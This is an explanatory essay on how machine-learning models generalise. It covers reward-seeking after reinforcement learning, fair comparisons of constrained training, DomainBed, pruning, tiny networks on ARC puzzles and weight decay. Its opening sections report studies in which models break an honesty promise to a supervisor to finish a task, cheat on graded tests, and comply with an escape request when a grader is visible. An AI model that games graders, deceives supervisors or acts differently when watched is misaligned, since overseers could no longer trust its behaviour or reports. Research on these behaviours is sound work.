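One test measured honesty rather than punctuation. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time when the documents stated that graders reward finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they stated that graders reward honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because they repeatedly mentioned honesty.

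This is good evidence that the o3 run increased sensitivity to the grader, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety, because Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints with different amounts of training rather than runs with different numbers of environments. The effect may also be specific to some models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted under the name vigji on 4 December 2026, reports that the same experiment found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference. A direct test of the effect of variety would give several copies of one model the same amount of training, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, and apply the same measure to each.

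Deliberately bad environments have a clearer effect. Højmark and colleagues compared an open OpenAI model with a version trained to cheat on tests, and the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the weblog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most faulty environments they could find. The model also cheated on other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was in plain view. It had formed a general category of tasks with a grader, and its cheating extended only to new tasks in that category.

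### Broadening the data for alignment

If a model trains only as a chatbot, its good behaviour may not carry over to rare decisions with high stakes, such as whether to resist being shut down. Some alignment researchers therefore propose adding many such decisions to the training data and varying the setting, length and wording of each, so that the model can't tie the right choice to incidental details. Randomised simulators vary physical properties such as friction for the same reason.

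The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports a similar experiment. The researchers mixed a small share of realistic conversations into the usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. The gains extended to new domains. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on deception and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task), and training without any health or science data improved results on health. Harmful prompts and further harmful training also did less damage to the model than to one trained without the added conversations.

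The benchmarks can't show why the model improved. A model could do well on a test of honesty because it cares about honesty, or because it recognises the test and expects graders to reward honesty. The resistance to harmful training is somewhat better evidence, since it suggests the traits are not easy to remove, but it fits either explanation.

Developers can remedy an ordinary shortcut by adding examples where it fails, such as blond men in the celebrity portraits. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work for reward-seeking. The grader's score determines the right answer for every added example, so a model that predicts the score correctly gets full marks. Adding faulty graders makes the problem worse because they give reward-seeking an advantage. Better graders remove that advantage, but training still doesn't favour a well-intentioned model over a reward-seeking one.

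A low rate of cheating is still worth having. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a December 2026 benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated in at least 10%. Unlike the o3 checkpoints, these are finished products, so growing attention to the grader during one stage of training doesn't necessarily produce a model that often cheats in use. But the benchmark also has a grader, and the most important case for the proposal is when nobody is scoring the model. Reinforcement learning can't include that case because it needs a score to learn from.

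## Constrained training against well-tuned ordinary training

Researchers who propose a constraint usually tune it more carefully than the ordinary training they compare it with, so the benefit of better tuning can be mistaken for a benefit of the constraint.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose two training methods are equally good, and each method's test scores follow a bell curve across settings, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher tries one setting of ordinary training and 20 of the new method, and reports the best score for each, the new method will score 1.9 points higher on average. If the researcher tries five settings of ordinary training instead, the average gap is still 0.7 points. Some of the gains from constraints are no bigger than this, including those of Teney and colleagues and of OccamNets on photographs of activities.

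A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same number of settings to try and the same amount of computing. If the constrained network trains for longer, ordinary training should get the same extra time. The whole search should also be repeated with new random seeds, because a single search can do well by chance. The hardest rule to follow is that nobody may use data from the shifted test source until all the settings are fixed.

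### Choosing the strength of a penalty

Developers usually choose λ, the strength of a penalty, by picking the value that scores best on held-out data from the training source. These data don't include the shift that the network will face at test time. On Ahuja and colleagues' coloured digits with noisy labels, a network that classifies by colour gets about 85% on held-out training pictures, while one that classifies by shape gets 75%. A developer who relies on these scores will turn off any penalty that makes the network use shape. Colour matches the label in only 10% of test pictures, so the network will then get about 10% on them instead of 75%.

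Tuning on labelled pictures from the test environment would find the right λ, but those pictures show that colour no longer predicts the label, and a developer who has them could train on them directly. The same problem affects the choice of when to stop training. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that saved versions of a network with high accuracy on held-out training data often did badly on the shifted test, and attributes this to misleading correlations in the held-out data.

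*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It compares three such rules on seven image datasets, each containing several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each network was trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the one left out. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains. "Invariance" is invariant risk minimisation, one of the two constraints that Ahuja and colleagues combined.

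| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Ordinary, coloured digits | Invariance, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| held-out pictures from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| pictures from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the coloured digits, the invariance penalty beats ordinary training by almost 12 points when researchers tune on the test domain, and has no advantage when they tune on held-out training pictures. Both results are correct, but a developer without test data would get the second.

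Leaving out each training domain in turn imitates a shift, but it relies on the new domain differing from the training domains in the way they differ from one another. That assumption fails badly on the coloured digits, which account for most of the drop from 67.0% to 63.8% in the average for ordinary training.

The choice of rule matters on real photographs too. Tuning on the test domain raised the accuracy of ordinary training on Terra Incognita's wildlife pictures from 47.2% to 52.7%. This 5.5-point gain is nearly as large as the 6.6-point gain that Ahuja and colleagues reported for their bottleneck on pictures from the same collection.

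### DomainBed

These figures come from DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods under equal conditions. Several of the eight penalise a network when its internal representation differs between domains. The researchers tried each method with 20 randomly chosen settings for each test domain, and repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

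No method beat ordinary training's average by more than 1 point under any of the three rules. On four datasets, tuned ordinary training also beat the best published results the researchers had found. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with the earlier record of 84.5%. The researchers credit a larger network, careful tuning and altered training pictures, and point out that rival methods might improve with the same changes.

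DomainBed shows that eight particular additions to training gave little benefit over a strong baseline, which is limited evidence against constraints in general. The ordinary baseline on photographs already included a form of varied training, with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such alterations as a way of removing features. DomainBed also didn't test description length, network size or very long training.

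Later work improved on these scores, though often by changing ordinary training. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged a network's weights over many steps of training to reach a wide valley in the loss, the kind of solution Branwen hopes to find with high learning rates. Across five of the datasets, it scored an average of 1.6 points higher than earlier methods. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) tuned parts of ordinary training that earlier comparisons had left alone, such as length, starting weights and regularisation. This added more than 5 points to the older baseline and beat the specialised methods of the time. Some of that gain comes from regularisation, so whether training counts as "ordinary" or "constrained" depends partly on what has become standard.

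### When the pretrained model has seen the test

Most recent comparisons start from a model that has already trained on a huge collection of pictures from the web. That collection includes sketches and cartoons, so the model has already seen them even if the developer leaves them out of the final round of training. A method may therefore score well because it preserves what the model learned from those pictures.

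In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak and colleagues divided DomainBed's test pictures by how closely the pretrained model already matched each one to its class name. Recent methods did very well on the close matches, but every method tested struggled on the rest. Much of the progress on DomainBed since 2020 therefore reflects better pretraining.

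In 2026, biologists at the University of Exeter made a related complaint about image models in ecology. According to Geekweek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, they argue that a model trained on stock photographs of cats will do well on other stock photographs, but that this is weak evidence that it can find cats in the wild. They recommend testing each model in the setting where people will use it.

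### Beating the trend

Networks that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on shifted data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, 2021) showed this by plotting many models' accuracy on ordinary data against their accuracy on shifted data. The points fell close to a line on rescaled axes for new photographs of familiar objects, satellite images and wildlife pictures, even though the models varied in design, size and length of training.

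A constraint that raises accuracy on shifted data may therefore have made the network better in general, as more training data would. To find out whether it did something specific to the shift, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure they call effective robustness, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the trend predicts from ordinary accuracy

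In a study of 204 networks, most methods meant to increase robustness had little effect by this measure on natural shifts, even when they helped with artificial damage such as noise.

The measure changes how we read some earlier results. When Chang and colleagues strengthened the simplicity bias of an image model, its accuracy rose by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1 points on the shifted test set CIFAR-10.1. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that each extra point on CIFAR-10 came with about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, so the trend predicts a gain of about 1.2 points there. The other 0.9 points amount to about 18 of the roughly 2,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.1, which is weak evidence that simplicity itself helped with the shift.

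The trend has exceptions. *Accuracy on the Line* found a much looser relation for some kinds of image noise and for tissue slides from a new hospital, where networks with similar ordinary accuracy could differ widely after the shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that the networks with the best ordinary accuracy could be among the worst after a shift, and argued that earlier studies had missed this by comparing too narrow a range of networks. The coloured digits are an extreme example of this reversal. A constraint can help most in such cases, but ordinary validation data are also most misleading there.

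The largest known departure above the trend came from training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and compared it with a standard network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%. CLIP had trained on 400 million pictures from the web and had not been tuned to ImageNet. When the researchers adapted it to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by 9 points and its average accuracy under shift fell slightly. But web pictures include many sketches, so the sketch test was less of a shift for CLIP, which explains part of its advantage.

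### Pruned networks

Pruning makes a network smaller after training. In the most common version, a developer deletes the weights closest to zero, often 90% or more of the network's weights, and trains the rest further. Accuracy on data like the training data may hardly change, so pruning is a convenient way to test whether lower capacity helps when the data shift.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that pruned networks lost little accuracy overall, but their extra errors were concentrated on a small set of unusual pictures. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to noise, blur and similar damage. In a follow-up using the celebrity portraits, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues found that pruning did most harm to groups that were rare in the training data. Huang and colleagues' account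 of small networks would predict this, since a weight that matters only for a rare group, such as blond men, does little to lower the average loss.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) got better results in *A Winning Hand*, apparently because they pruned differently. They confirmed that the usual methods reduced accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, but some networks pruned in the "lottery ticket" style matched or beat the full network. This style of pruning finds a small set of connections inside the large network and trains it from its original or early weights, instead of trimming the finished network. Damaged pictures still show the usual subjects, however, so this result doesn't address Hooker and colleagues' finding about rare cases.

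When a pruned network does better, the cause may be the extra training that pruning involves rather than the network's smaller size. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* and found that some of the improvement came from the extra training. The smaller size helped mainly when some training labels were wrong, because the smaller network fitted fewer of the errors.

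### Small networks on abstract puzzles

The best-known successes of very small networks are on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "move every object one square to the right", and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder.

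Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. The network turns a random code into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training minimises the number of bits in the code plus the number needed to correct errors in the known grids. Liao and Gu hope that the shortest description of the known grids will also fill in the missing one correctly.

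In one puzzle, boxes take their colour from their position: red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. The code had 18 parts, and 14 of them dropped to zero information during training. The other four recorded where the dividing lines ran and which colour went with which direction, which is a good abstraction of the puzzle. When one of those four also dropped to zero, as happened in some repeats, the network usually failed. In other puzzles, CompressARC could generally continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

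CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, while a standard image network trained on the same data solved 0.75%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, though, because the two networks also have very different designs. Liao and Gu built CompressARC so that swapping colours, rotating the grids or reordering the examples changes its output in the same way, and gave it operations such as shifting by one square. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to refine this design. A search program with hand-written rules and no neural network scored 40% on another set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so built-in knowledge can help a lot on this benchmark.

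CompressARC's objective also compresses less than its name suggests, because it counts the bits in the code but not those in the network's weights. If the weights can store 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure from Morris and colleagues, they could hold about 90 grids of the largest size, and a typical puzzle has ten or fewer. CompressARC is closer to Alemi and colleagues' noisy bottleneck than to a network with a short description.

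*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It applies these layers repeatedly, improving a draft answer up to 16 times. Trained on 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles and tested on 423,000, the two-layer model reached 87.4% accuracy, while a four-layer version using about the same amount of computation reached 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted. The result is good evidence for using a small network when data are scarce, but the test puzzles are of the same kind as the training ones.

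For the ARC puzzles, it trained on about 1,000 altered copies of each example, with colours swapped and grids rotated or moved, using four powerful processors for about three days. The training data included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to the puzzles themselves. The table compares the small networks with current large models, whose scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a page kept by the foundation that runs the benchmarks. The small networks' ARC-AGI-1 scores are for the public evaluation puzzles.

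| System | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | only the puzzle being solved | 20% | about 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC and similar puzzles, with altered copies | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | far more | vast general data | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | far more | vast general data | 98.5% | 95.8% |

When the Tiny Recursive Model appeared in October 2025, it beat several large language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Large proprietary models have since overtaken it, and so has an open-source system running without internet access, which won the ARC-AGI-2 competition on 4 December 2026 with 91.25%, according to the winners' announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The small networks still achieve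 a remarkable amount with few resources, but their results no longer suggest that large networks are missing something.

It is also doubtful that the benchmark measures OOD generalisation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) studied a published version of the model that scored 40%. The model receives a label for each puzzle, which it learns during training. When the researchers replaced the right label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero, even though the grids were unchanged. The model therefore can't work out a new puzzle's rule without first training on that puzzle's examples. It scored 29.25% without a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each test puzzle.

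The same seems true of its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* concludes that most of the model's performance came from memorising solutions to the tasks in the evaluation, with little benefit from training on other puzzles. For both models, answering correctly mostly means extending a rule from a few examples to another grid in the same puzzle. This is a hard test of learning from little data, but the rule is the same in training and test.

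Large models may do well on ARC puzzles partly because they have already seen similar ones. ARC Prize (2025) thinks the public and private puzzles may be so similar that a model can overfit to the format without memorising any answers. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt had never mentioned that code.

ARC-AGI-3 makes the shift larger by replacing the grids with unfamiliar games that have no instructions. Large models have now mastered these too, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 97.72% and GPT-6.2 scoring 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Test conditions therefore also matter here, and a comparison of network sizes would have to keep them the same.

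### Heavier weight decay when text is scarce

Most work on language models leaves weight decay at a standard value. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tuned it for a future in which compute is plentiful but new text is scarce. They trained on only 200 million tokens of web text, repeating it as many times as helped.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, larger models eventually did worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss on held-out text than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for the two larger models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value, and loss then fell steadily with size. From this trend, they estimate that an extremely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with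 3.75 for the best model with standard weight decay. The difference of 0.32 means that the extremely large model would give the right token about 38% more probability on a typical prediction.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model could store about 5 billion bits by Morris and colleagues' measure, roughly five times the number needed to store the training text. So the best results came from a network with ample capacity and a strong penalty on using it. This is closer to Wilson's soft preference, or to Branwen's very large network, than to a small network.

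Combining several separately trained models lowered the loss further, to an estimated 3.17 as the number and size of the models grow without limit. The combination did better when each model was trained with half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data, which made each one overfit more. A constraint that is best for one network may therefore be too strong for networks that will be combined. The researchers suggest that models trained this way pick up different features of the text, and that averaging their predictions keeps what is useful in each.

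All of these losses are for held-out text from the same source as the training text. Kim and colleagues also measured two results outside that source. The first used three sets of questions about science and everyday physical tasks. One set, ARC Easy, is unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Their best combination of models beat the best model with standard weight decay by 9% on average. Among single models with heavy weight decay, larger ones also did better. The researchers used held-out text to fix every setting before they looked at the questions, so this part of the study meets the strictest condition for a fair comparison.

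In the second, they further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and tested it on mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 30.6% with standard settings to 35.8% with smaller batches and repeated passes, and to 40.6% with eight models combined. Heavier weight decay did not help here.

The gain on the science and everyday questions is real, but it follows the general trend. Models with lower loss on held-out web text also made fewer mistakes on these questions, whether the lower loss came from weight decay, model size or averaging.
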